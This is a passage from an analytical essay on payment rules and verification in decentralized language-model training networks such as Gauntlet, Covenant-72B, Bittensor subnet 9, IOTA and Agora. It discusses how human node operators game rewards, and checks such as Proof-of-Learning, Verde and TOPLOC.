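Every round moves a parameter by α, so dividing by α expresses the difference in rounds. The limit in the run was 3. If every sampled parameter has moved in one direction, a node three rounds behind scores exactly 3. But parameters also move back and forth. If the moves were random, a node three rounds behind would score about 1.5 on average, and the average would pass the limit only after about 15 missed rounds. Lidin and colleagues call the score a heuristic. The later code change lowered the limit to 2.

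A node also fails if it misses the upload window, sends nothing or sends data in the wrong format. Each time a node fails this set of checks, the validator multiplies the node's μ by 0.75, so three failures in a row leave 0.75³ ≈ 0.42 of the original value. If μ is already negative, the penalty raises it instead, and three failures would move a μ of −0.40 to −0.17. Nodes with a negative μ usually earn little anyway.

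### From score to payment

The two parts of the score multiply:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating.

The validator then subtracts the lowest PeerScore in the network from each node's score, squares the results and divides each square by their sum. Suppose three nodes have scores of 12, 11 and 10. The first two are 2 and 1 above the minimum, which gives squares of 4 and 1, so they earn 80 and 20 percent of the reward and the third earns nothing. Without the squaring, the first two would earn 67 and 33 percent.

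A second example, with invented ratings, shows how the parts combine.

| Node | LossRating | μ | PeerScore | Share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and punctual | 30 | 1 | 30 | 62% |
| Weaker but punctual | 20 | 1 | 20 | 27% |
| Strong, three failed checks | 30 | 0.42 | 12.7 | 11% |
| Copier | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The strong node that failed three checks earns less than half as much as the weaker node that failed none. Punctuality has such a large effect on pay because squaring reduces a multiplier of 0.42 to 0.18.

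Lidin and colleagues chose to square each node's score above the minimum so that an operator with ten processors would combine them into one strong node instead of registering ten weak ones. Whether this works depends on how fast the score grows with computing power. If ten nodes each score 1 above the minimum, their squares add up to 10. One combined node earns more only if it scores more than √10, or about 3.2, above the minimum. Their simulations show that a node with more data gets a higher rating, but not that ten times the hardware would raise the rating this far.

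Subtracting the minimum also makes every node's pay depend on the lowest score. If a fourth node with a score of zero joins the three with 12, 11 and 10, their shares change from 80, 20 and 0 percent to 39, 33 and 27 percent. The operator in second place could therefore gain by registering a useless node. An open network probably has some nodes scoring near zero most of the time, since copiers end up there, so payments may be much more even than one would expect from the squaring.

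### Who gets to change the model

Every node above the minimum earns something, but only the top 15 contribute to the combined update, each with a weight of one fifteenth. The nodes ranked below them serve as a reserve, and one quickly replaces any top node that becomes unreliable.

Nodes could modify their software to combine the updates differently, but their models would then diverge from the validator's and their scores would fall. This gives them a reason to use the list of 15 that the validator publishes. Several validators, each with a deposit of tokens at stake, contribute to the payments. Anyone could join the training in this run, but only the validator with the largest deposit chose the list, which determined whose work counted. That validator also supplied the saved copies of the model from which newcomers started.

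A node that sends an update a thousand times larger than the others can dominate the average even when all nodes have equal weight. Learn Bittensor reports that someone disrupted the whole network on Christmas Day by sending very large values, which kept the developers working for 48 hours. Keeping only the signs after averaging doesn't solve this. If 14 nodes send −1 for a parameter and one sends +100, the total is +86 and the parameter moves up. Gauntlet therefore scales every update to the same length before combining them. For the later 72-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues instead scaled updates relative to their median length.

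Scaling had no effect on convergence in a simulation where all nodes cooperated, and in practice it greatly reduced the impact of faulty nodes. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a node can still do harm before its score falls, or if the tests miss its behaviour. The top 15 always undergo the fast checks, which cover timing, format and synchronisation but not loss. A node that earned a high rating and then began sending bad updates could therefore stay on the list until it was randomly picked for a loss test that exposed it.

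### An immediate fall in loss and a good final model

The organisers wanted a good model after 20,000 rounds, while Gauntlet rewards a fall in loss within one round. These aims are related because the falls in loss over all the rounds add up to the first loss minus the last. Paying for the whole network's actual progress in every round would therefore amount to paying for a low final loss.

Gauntlet instead pays each node for the effect its update has when tested, and doesn't reduce the payment if the update makes later progress harder. Suppose one kind of update lowers the loss by 0.003 per round for 100 rounds, but only by 0.0005 per round for the next 100. Another lowers it by 0.002 per round for all 200. After 100 rounds, the first kind has lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.20. After 200 rounds, the totals are 0.35 and 0.40. Nodes that send the first kind win every ranking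 in the first 100 rounds, so the network follows their path.

The later slowdown does not reduce the nodes' combined payout in tokens, because their shares always add up to 100 percent, whether the loss is falling quickly or not at all. A disappointing model might lower the token's price and hurt everyone, but a single node's choices have little effect on that.

This problem is narrower than Holmstrom and Milgrom's, in which pay covers only some of the tasks. Here the validator tests on random samples of the same text the model is supposed to learn, so the remaining conflict is between immediate and later progress.

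Lidin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this conflict. They compared the run with a centralised one using AdamW, a standard optimiser, and found that the network's loss fell faster only in the first half. They suggest that nodes had processed more data than the default or had tuned their settings "to instantaneously improve loss". The second explanation would fit an early lead that didn't last. But DeMo and AdamW are different algorithms, so their loss curves could diverge and then converge even if every node ran the default program. Testing the explanation would require a second run with the same optimiser and fixed settings.

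### The case for letting nodes deviate

An organiser could forbid such tuning by checking that nodes carry out exactly the prescribed calculation, for example by recomputing part of it. Lidin and colleagues object that this would also rule out improvements. A node that uses more text than the recipe specifies sends a better update and earns more under Gauntlet, but it would fail a test for an exact match. Operators can also earn more by buying faster hardware, improving their connection or writing more efficient code, so the organisers don't have to find these improvements themselves.

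Uncooperative participants also seem to have pushed the project in this direction. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* describes how nodes in an early version experimented with the system, attacked it and optimised for rewards in unexpected ways. Sam Dare, one of the researchers behind Gauntlet, summed up the lesson as "Don't fight your miners" (miners are Bittensor's paid nodes). The team stopped trying to control them and relied on incentives instead.

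Competition soon forced nodes to deviate from the default program to take part. According to Learn Bittensor, the network's documentation, nodes that run only that program score too low to stay registered. Another page, *anatomy of incentive mechanism*, tells designers to expect this and to steer miners' "relentless tendency to optimize their scores" towards the outcome they want.

The argument for deviation is strongest when it increases speed. A node that processes twice as much text in 84 seconds gives the network a less noisy gradient, which helps both in the next round and over the whole run. The argument is weaker for settings such as how quickly old gradients fade from a node's buffer, because the best value for the next round may not be the best for the whole run. Gauntlet can't distinguish these two kinds of improvement. The organisers also may not learn what a successful node did,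 because it uploads only its update, so they may be unable to repeat the improvement in another run or check whether it had side effects.

In the later 72-billion-parameter run, the organisers took back some of this freedom. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that the organisers shorten the time allowed for processing when they notice nodes working faster. The run then finishes sooner, and the amount of text the nodes have used is easier to estimate. But an operator who finds a faster method keeps the advantage only until the others catch up, and slower nodes may no longer finish in time.

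### The 20,000-round run

The 1.2-billion-parameter run lasted 20,000 rounds of 84 seconds each, or a little over 19 days. The default program had a target of about 400,000 tokens per node per round, although a single H100, a fast data-centre processor, could process more in that time. For the AdamW comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model on the same collection of text using 15 nodes, each processing 400,000 tokens per round, for a total of 120 billion tokens over the whole run.

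The Gauntlet paper tests the finished models on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Easy (elementary-level questions). It also quotes published results for an earlier model trained with DeMo on different text.

| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
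| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |
| Earlier DeMo model | 100 billion | 48.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

The first two models performed about equally well. Both beat the earlier DeMo model by similar margins, so the choice of text is more likely than Gauntlet to explain that gap. The results are good evidence that open, paid participation didn't ruin the model, and that whatever the nodes changed didn't noticeably lower these three scores. They show no sign of a large drift from the stated objective, though three multiple-choice tests could miss a change in some other ability.

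Efficiency is harder to judge from this comparison because nobody controlled how many tokens the nodes processed. If the estimate of 100 to 200 billion covers only the 15 nodes whose updates counted, the average node used between 333,000 and 667,000 tokens per round. The network would then have matched AdamW with anywhere from 17 percent less text to 67 percent more. Its early lead in training loss could also reflect either better methods or more data. Lidin and colleagues accordingly call the model competitive per iteration, not per token. Templar's model card says that the run converged faster than AdamW but omits that this was true only in the first half.

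A comparison per round also doesn't measure the total computation used. According to Learn Bittensor, the run used about 200 processors. If each had been a separate node processing the default amount, the network would have processed 80 million tokens per round and used the results from 6 million. The other 92.5 percent would not have contributed to training, although the nodes that processed them could still earn cryptocurrency tokens. The run also had an advantage over the AdamW baseline because the validator could choose the 15 best-rated nodes from a larger group.

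No run used the same open network with a different payment rule, such as equal pay for every punctual update, so it's impossible to say how much of the result was due to Gauntlet. Fixing the number of tokens per node would make the comparison fairer, but it would also remove one of the main ways Gauntlet encourages nodes to improve.

### A node with double data and a node three steps behind

Since the live run couldn't isolate the effect of the ratings, Lidin and colleagues simulated three nodes. One processed the default 400,000 tokens per round, another processed 800,000, and the third paused for three rounds early on, then continued with its outdated model. The LossScores varied so much from round to round that a single score was of little use for judging a node, but the order of the nodes was far more consistent. The LossRating soon put the node with double the data clearly ahead of the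 default one, and the delayed node fell behind.

The second result matters because the delayed node might have passed the synchronisation check. If the sampled parameters had moved back and forth, its SyncScore would have been below the limit of 3. The ratings therefore provide a second way to catch nodes that have fallen behind.

The simulated nodes differed in how much data they used and whether their model was outdated. In both cases the payment matches the organisers' interests, since more data is better and an outdated model is worse. No simulated node copied updates, registered twice, or improved the loss immediately at the expense of later rounds. The simulations therefore support the claim that Gauntlet can recognise useful work, but they do not show how well it resists a node that looks for ways to score well without submitting a good update.

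### When the models diverged

Gauntlet depends on all participants holding the same model. In an earlier experimental version, Lidin and colleagues let the nodes' models and the validator's drift partly apart. They ran into serious problems because it was hard to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the two models.

This can happen in a model with one parameter. Suppose the loss is ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. The node's copy is at 1.0 and the validator's is at 0.1. The node correctly computes that x should decrease and sends an update of −0.3, which lowers the loss on its own copy from 0.5 to 0.245. On the validator's copy, the same update overshoots zero and raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.02, so the node receives a negative score even though it did the work honestly.

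Gauntlet can pay only for training methods that keep every node's copy of the model identical. Asynchronous methods, and those in which nodes exchange updates only with their neighbours, let the copies differ, so the validator has no single model on which to compare updates. Lidin and colleagues add that asynchronous nodes' copies still have to stay close to one another, which is harder to encourage without a common reference. An organiser who wants to pay by measured loss therefore has to make fast nodes wait at the end of every round and exclude nodes that can't keep up.

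## Records of other training networks

After the 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run, Covenant AI used the same payment rule for a model sixty times larger. Other organisations have trained models over the internet under different rules. The people who ran these networks wrote nearly all the published records, and they benefit if the networks look successful. The records also need careful reading because a poorly targeted reward may change the resulting model or may only waste machines and money.

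### Covenant-72B and the nodes that stayed away

Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for Covenant AI, trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor. The network was permissionless, but each node needed at least eight B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips. Each round used at most 20 updates. On average, 24.4 nodes sent an update and the validator selected 16.9. At least 70 registrations contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the number of participants because registrations can change hands, but the number of operators could be lower because one operator can hold several registrations.

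About three in ten updates therefore never reached the model. If attendance had been steady, the limit of 20 would have excluded only 4.4 updates per round, and the other 3.1 must have failed the validator's checks or scored badly. The work of about 60 processors went unused in a typical round, although some of the surplus was an intentional reserve. This wasted effort but did not cause drift, because the nodes trained on parts of the same collection of web text. Leaving some of them out makes the combined update noisier without changing its target.

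Low attendance changed how the organisers trained the model. They had planned to shrink the nodes' step size on a fixed schedule, from 0.00012 to a tenth of that. Towards the middle of the run, they saw that too few nodes were taking part to get through the planned amount of text before the schedule ended, so they held the step size flat for 13,500 local steps, about 7 percent of the run, and then let it shrink again. The main phase took about 6,100 rounds. It would have needed about 4,600 with 20 nodes in every round, or about 5,500 at the reported average of 16.9. The operators' absence therefore altered the schedule, but the objective stayed the same because the text did. Without a parallel run on the original schedule, nobody can tell whether the change helped or hurt the final model.

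Later, the loss and several other measures began to level off. The organisers had been applying the full average of the nodes' changes in each round, and cutting this to 65 percent helped. In the earlier example of two nodes with different curvatures, the model settles where the nodes' changes average to zero, so a smaller server step would not move it. A smaller step does reduce random jitter, so the plateau looks more like noise than client drift, although compression and the buffers of unsent values make the real run more complicated than the example.

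### Benchmarks without a control

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with models trained in conventional data centres and on two networks that admitted only approved nodes. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
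|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Open network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Vetted nodes | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
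| Psyche Consilience | Vetted nodes | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models of similar size, so its network is very unlikely to have drifted far from next-word prediction. But the comparison can't rule out a smaller drift, because it is "not fully controlled", as Lidin and colleagues warn. The models differ in training text, tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), training recipes and amount of training text. Lidin and colleagues think that text and recipe, rather than the network, mainly explain why Covenant-72B scored lower on tests such as HellaSwag. Those differences could also explain its higher scores, which are therefore weak evidence in favour of the network.

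Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU in the last 90 rounds, when the organisers switched to a more carefully chosen mixture of text. Three quarters of it was instructions, synthetic web pages, code and mathematics. These rounds used only 1.3 percent of all the tokens, but they raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, while HellaSwag fell from 81.4 to 80.6. The gain on MMLU was larger than the three points by which Covenant-72B had trailed K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which were both trained in data centres. Changing the text also changed the stated objective F, but the organisers did this deliberately, so it isn't drift.

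Lidin and colleagues also ran small experiments comparing their method with ordinary AdamW training on the same text, and again saw improvements on ARC and MMLU. This is better evidence than the table, though only for small models. The table's comparison models are also relatively easy to beat, since Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and newer models of that size perform better.

The chat version of Covenant-72B provides even less evidence about the network, because the organisers did its additional training offline. It beat K2's chat version on a test of following instructions, 64.7 percent to 45.5, but trailed it on school mathematics, 63.9 to 79.0. Such large gaps in opposite directions probably reflect differences in the two teams' chat data.

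### Two runs with vetted nodes

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience are not useful contrasts to Covenant-72B because node approval is not the main way they differ from it. The figures here also come from Lidin and colleagues, whose project competes with both.

INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 processors in total. Each node took 100 local steps between exchanges, more than three times as many as in Covenant-72B. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of exchange. The finished model matched the smaller LLaMA-2-7B on ARC-Challenge and did worse on HellaSwag and MMLU. It had trained on half as many tokens as LLaMA-2-7B, and Lidin and colleagues add that such infrequent exchange reduces performance. Either could explain the weaker results without any change in the objective.

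Psyche Consilience did worst, although it had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and slightly more training text. Its MMLU score of 24.2 percent is about what guessing would produce, since each question has four possible answers. But it scored 76.1 percent on everyday physical reasoning, close to INTELLECT-1's 77.4, so it had learned something. Client drift can't explain the low MMLU score, because Psyche's nodes exchanged updates after every step, and neither can unknown participants, because the organisers had approved everyone. The model had trained partly on computer code and on text in many languages, which English school questions don't test. Lidin and colleagues also tested a model from the first run of an ongoing project, and had to use different software for it. These records don't show that vetting nodes makes a model better or worse.

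### A contest between complete models

Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and payment rule. On subnet 9, each miner trained and published its own complete model, and the best model won almost all the money. *LLM pretraining* (2024), a white paper by the subnet's operator, Macrocosmos, describes the rules and promotes the results. No server combined updates, so an aggregation gap was impossible, and the record is only about payment.

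Validators tested the models on random samples from a large public collection of text. For each sample they compared every pair of models by perplexity. A newer model beat an older one only if

newer model's perplexity < (1 − ε) × older model's perplexity,

with ε (epsilon) set at 0.005. Without this margin, a miner could have downloaded the leading model, changed it slightly and taken over the reward. Each model's win rate R, the share of comparisons it won, then determined its share of the payment:

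share of model i = e^(Rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(Rⱼ/T).

The constant T was 0.01, so a small lead in win rate greatly raised a miner's pay. If two miners' models had win rates of 0.90 and 0.87, the first miner would earn e³, or about 20, times as much as the second. In practice, the miner with the best model received more than 95 percent of the miners' pay. Macrocosmos wanted a few committed experts who would keep improving the best model, and argued that users mostly want the leading model.

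The same rule gave the leader a reason to keep its best work private. Suppose the leader has published a model with a perplexity of 10.00 and has an unpublished one at 9.80. It already receives nearly all the money, so publishing the better model would earn nothing extra and give its rivals a better starting point. If a rival overtakes it with 9.94, the leader can publish the hidden model and win again, because 9.80 is more than half a percent below 9.94. Macrocosmos admits that this "reveals a design flaw". It planned to shrink the margin over time, so that a leader who published nothing new would become easier to overtake. It also opened a second contest with a margin of 0.1 percent to compare the effects.

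Hoarding delayed the public release of improvements and led other miners to use computing power catching up with models that already existed, but it did not make the published models worse at predicting text. Macrocosmos estimates that miners had earned about 5 million dollars in total by August 2024. The white paper gives no figure for how much of this went to leaders who were holding back better models.

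Macrocosmos also warns that a miner could alter a model so that it still predicts text almost as well but resists further training by others. A test of perplexity alone would miss this damage, as in the earlier example of opposite errors in two parameters. By contrast, when outsized updates disrupted Templar on Christmas Day, everyone could see at once that something was wrong.

### What the contest rewarded

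The published results suggest that the contest shaped the models towards the text it scored them on. The table gives perplexities on three collections of text, where lower is better. Macrocosmos used Falcon RefinedWeb to score its contest for models of about 700 million parameters. By the time of the white paper, it had switched to FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that the Gauntlet run also used.

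| Model | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9, 769 million parameters | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
| Subnet 9, 6.9 billion | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B, 6.9 billion | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B, 7.2 billion | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

The smaller subnet model has lower perplexity than GPT-2 Large on all three collections, by 35 percent on Falcon RefinedWeb and about 20 percent on the other two. The larger model beats Falcon-7B on FineWeb-Edu but does worse on the other two. Macrocosmos nevertheless concludes that its models matched Falcon-7B "across every benchmark test that was used".

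Falcon-7B trained largely on RefinedWeb, which gives it an advantage on that collection. Perplexity per token also depends on the tokenizer, so comparing two models on one collection can mislead. But the tokenizer would affect all three columns in much the same direction, so it can't easily explain why the larger subnet model wins on one collection and loses on the others. Most likely, miners trained for the test that paid them. Macrocosmos expected this and warned that miners had no incentive to use other datasets.

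Organisers can see and correct this kind of goal gap. They used performance on one collection of text as a stand-in for general capability, and the miners produced a model that fits that text. Macrocosmos planned to add tests of coding and mathematics. Its charts also show the loss in the 7-billion-parameter contest dropping suddenly when it changed the dataset, partly because the new text is easier to predict. The same Mistral-7B model has a perplexity 21 percent lower on FineWeb-Edu than on Falcon RefinedWeb.

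### Paying for work instead of winning

A year later, the same company announced a replacement. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that paying only the winner had "encouraged model hoarding". It had also required every miner to have enough memory for a complete model. In IOTA, miners work on one model together and each holds only some of its layers, so no miner has a complete model to hide.

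In IOTA, a central program called the orchestrator assigns layers to miners and decides when they combine their work. It includes a miner's work only if the miner has completed a minimum number of batches. With a minimum of 20, miners that have completed 50, 30 and 19 batches contribute 80 in total, because the last miner's 19 are excluded. If miners drew on different kinds of text, this cut-off would shift the objective towards the faster miners' text. That is unlikely in IOTA because text enters at the first layer and passes through the rest, so a miner in the middle has no text of its own.

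Miners earn a fixed amount for each backward pass, the calculation that turns an error in the model's prediction into gradients. Quinque and colleagues say this removes the reason to manipulate how much work a miner appears to do. To check the work, validators pick miners at random, repeat part of their calculations and compare the results. Miners don't know when a validator is checking them.

IOTA pays miners for following instructions, whereas Gauntlet pays nodes for measured improvement and lets them choose how to achieve it. Quinque and colleagues accept that miners can't improve the algorithm under IOTA's design. The payment gap should then be narrow for the checked work, because miners earn money only for calculations that the organisers specified. But two passes earn the same even if one helps the model far more. The first release left out a method for estimating how much each miner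 improves the model, which was still under development.

Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary and present them as a plan to test in the live network. The results are evidence of what Macrocosmos thought had gone wrong on subnet 9, but they don't yet show that the proposed fix works.

### Agora and its central reference

Agora also divides a model by layers, and its record, unlike the others, includes a central run with the same data and method. Avraham and colleagues, who work for its operator, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards.

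Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but they also write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The model was split into seven stages of several layers each. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own machines in each of the other five. Only Pluralis machines computed the averages that kept the copies of each stage from drifting apart. Contributors needed fast connections and unmodified software, and a gatekeeper limited the run to about 60 of them at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses. Only 208 of these ever got in, and the others failed mainly because the run was full.

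The training loss reached 2.41 after 60,000 steps. For comparison, Pluralis trained the same kind of model on a dedicated cluster of identical machines with reliable connections. Both runs used the same compression and averaging method, so any difference in loss should come from unequal machines, departures and failed exchanges. The loss on the dedicated cluster was slightly lower, but the two curves stayed close together.

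The reference run lasted only 27,000 steps, however, so there is nothing to compare with more than half of the public run. The comparison also can't show whether compression did any harm, since both runs used it. Pluralis had planned a step-size schedule of 154,900 steps, so the step size was still above 60 percent of its peak when the public run stopped. The final loss may therefore be higher than it would have been if the schedule had been completed.

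Unequal speed didn't change the objective in Agora because fast and slow machines worked on the same kind of text. The averages gave more weight to machines that had processed more examples, but separate programs handed out the text and sent each example to whichever machine had capacity. Contributors who ran checked software also had little room to pursue a score of their own. Agora's record is strong evidence about honest machines that differ in speed and reliability, but weak evidence about operators who look for ways to earn more.

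### Copies that drifted and returned

Machines that held the same stage of Agora's model took their own training steps and averaged only 5 percent of their parameters every 20 steps. Each parameter could therefore diverge for 400 steps before it was averaged again. Avraham and colleagues compared saved copies from Pluralis's machines every 500 steps and found that the variance between copies grew in proportion to the time since they were last averaged.

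This pattern suggests that the copies separated mostly through noise, which averaging can remove, and not because some machines kept pulling the model the same way. In the earlier toy model, random errors make the typical deviation grow with the square root of time, so the variance grows linearly. Constant errors in different directions would make the variance grow with the square of time.

Around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, many exchanges with contributors failed and the copies moved further apart. The next successful averaging brought them back together, and Avraham and colleagues found that these spikes had no measurable effect on the loss. Near step 40,000, a large group of contributors also left at the same time. The loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. The drift stayed bounded, at least on the machines that Pluralis could inspect. Contributors'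 own copies probably diverged more, since their exchanges failed more often. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps might work better, because the copies moved apart slightly faster than their average moved forward.

A different error, in the stages' step counters, kept growing because nothing corrected it. Newcomers processed real examples for 100 steps before their work counted, so a stage with newcomers took slightly longer to reach the number of examples that made up a step. Only the five middle stages admitted newcomers, and by the end their counters were 540 steps behind those of the first and last stages. All the stages had still processed the same text. The only effect was that the slower stages were about 0.9 percent earlier in the step-size schedule, which is too little to matter.

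### When failed exchanges slow training

Pluralis also tested the system with a 1-billion-parameter model so that it could cause failures on purpose. In training, a machine computes its part of a prediction and later receives the error, which it uses to compute the gradient. The most damaging change Pluralis reports was letting the system send the error to a different machine, even though no participant was bad or slow. That machine used its own slightly different copy of the stage, so the gradient no longer matched the prediction. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same machine did both parts, which is a perplexity about 50 percent higher. The public run therefore sent each error back to the machine that had made the prediction.

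Large differences in speed did much less harm. Some machines processed ten times as many examples as others, and machines often joined and left, but the loss generally followed that of a run with equal machines and no turnover. Learning slowed for a while when Pluralis added machines with such slow connections that about a fifth of them failed repeatedly and dropped out.

In another test, Pluralis made some machines fail to exchange their parameters. The loss fell much more slowly while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed a round of averaging. After the faulty machines left, the loss fell from about 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test. The failures slowed the model's training but did not send it towards a different objective. In the public run, a machine that failed two of its last three rounds shut itself down and could rejoin only after catching up with the others.

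## What checks during a run can reveal

During training, a model's organisers can repeat some of the nodes' calculations, limit the influence of unusual updates, or test how saved copies of the model (checkpoints) behave. Each check misses some problems. For example, a node that follows its instructions exactly will pass when its calculations are repeated, even if those instructions lead the model away from F.

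### Repeating part of a node's work

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log that lets an outsider check a training run. The node saves its parameters every k steps and records its settings and the examples it used in each step. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next k steps on the same examples and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two are close enough, the verifier accepts that stretch of training.

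The verifier can't demand an exact match, because rounding differs between machines. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues measured the error from repetition as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting parameters gave 0.96, so the repeated model ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained one would. Settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

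The verifier therefore has to check short stretches, so the node has to save more copies. In this test, one pass over the data took 390 steps. If the node saves a copy every 39 steps and the verifier checks one stretch per pass, the node stores ten copies per pass and the verifier repeats a tenth of the training.

Jia and colleagues save effort by checking only the largest changes, since honest steps tend to be small. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that logs faked with little computation could pass. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

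In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the verifier instead picks stretches to check at random and reveals its choice only after the node has committed to its log. If a node has faked a tenth of the stretches, 20 random checks have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, chance of hitting at least one fake. If it has faked only 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Verifiers may also skip work, so the method plants harmless deviations in the log and pays verifiers for finding them.

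Recomputation works poorly for private data because the verifier needs to see the examples. A node can withhold each example until the verifier asks for it, but this gives little protection over a long run. If the verifier checks a random tenth of the data on every pass, it will have seen practically every record after 200 passes.

### A referee for disputes

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Gensyn, avoid the need for a tolerance by making honest calculations match to the last bit. An organiser gives the same task to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute.

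1. Each provider sends hashes of its checkpoints. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the underlying data change. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ.
2. The providers rerun the stretch before that checkpoint and save copies at shorter intervals. They repeat this until the referee has found the single training step where they diverged.
3. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as the multiplication of two matrices. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
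4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and the providers save 20 checkpoints at each level. The referee narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then to 20, then to one. The providers rerun 420 steps, about 5 percent of the training.

The providers' results match because they use RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. This slows training. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67 percent longer to train on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374 percent longer on the weaker T4. With two providers, the total computation is equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary runs on A100s or 9.5 on T4s. The slowdown is greater on the modest machines that an open network might want to attract. Even so, two providers need far less computation than a cryptographic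 proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times the original computation.

The referee reaches the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all the providers return the same wrong answer, it has no dispute to settle. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one processor per provider, so it could not have checked the eight-processor nodes of Covenant-72B.

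A more basic limit is that recomputation only checks whether providers ran the organiser's program correctly, so it can't detect drift that the program itself causes. In the earlier example, honest nodes took 30 and 10 local steps, and FedAvg brought the model to 3.38 instead of 5. Both nodes would pass every recomputation check. These checks could still help indirectly by confirming the step counts that FedNova needs for its correction.

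### Fingerprints of generated answers

In decentralized reinforcement learning, the trainer needs to check that the samplers used the right model to write their answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check that tolerates ordinary rounding differences. For every 32 tokens, the sampler packs the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all of the layer's values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The check uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least.

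The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Checking is faster than generation because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. *INTELLECT-2*, which used the method in its live run, reports a speedup of up to 100 times. The verifier can save more time by checking only a random selection of answers, since samplers don't know which ones it will pick.

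For each of the 128 values, the verifier compares the exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. In tests with different processors and software, at most 28 exponents differed for honest samplers. When Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed. The check made no errors in any of their tests.

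However, they chose the thresholds after looking at these same results, so the perfect score is not independent confirmation. There were also too few tests to rule out rare false alarms. Even if 1,200 honest answers pass without one, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.25 percent, which would matter in a network that fines samplers for failing.

Small changes are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues list minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning updates among the difficult cases. A sampler one training step behind might pass, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that a typical step leaves about 99 percent of the BF16 values unchanged. TOPLOC also can't show whether the right model chose the tokens, and *INTELLECT-2* checks the sampling separately. Because TOPLOC accepts ordinary rounding differences, it can also pass a sampler whose probabilities differ from the trainer's enough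 to make training collapse.

### The median and clipping

Robust aggregation rules are meant to withstand "Byzantine" nodes, which may send anything because they are malicious or faulty. In one of the simplest rules, the server takes the median of the nodes' values for each parameter, so an extremely high value has no more effect than a slightly high one.

Suppose five honest nodes have losses of equal curvature, with optima at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the organisers have promised them equal weight. Averaging their updates brings the model to 4, the stated optimum, but taking the median brings it to 0, because the middle update always comes from the group of three. Using the median instead of the mean raises F from 12 to 20 and the loss of each minority node from 18 to 50. The median is meant to defend against attacks, but here it removes all influence from two honest nodes.

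Centred clipping is less drastic. It shortens any update uᵢ that is further than a chosen radius from a reference point v, such as the previous combined update:

combined update = v + average of (uᵢ − v) × min(1, radius / ‖uᵢ − v‖).

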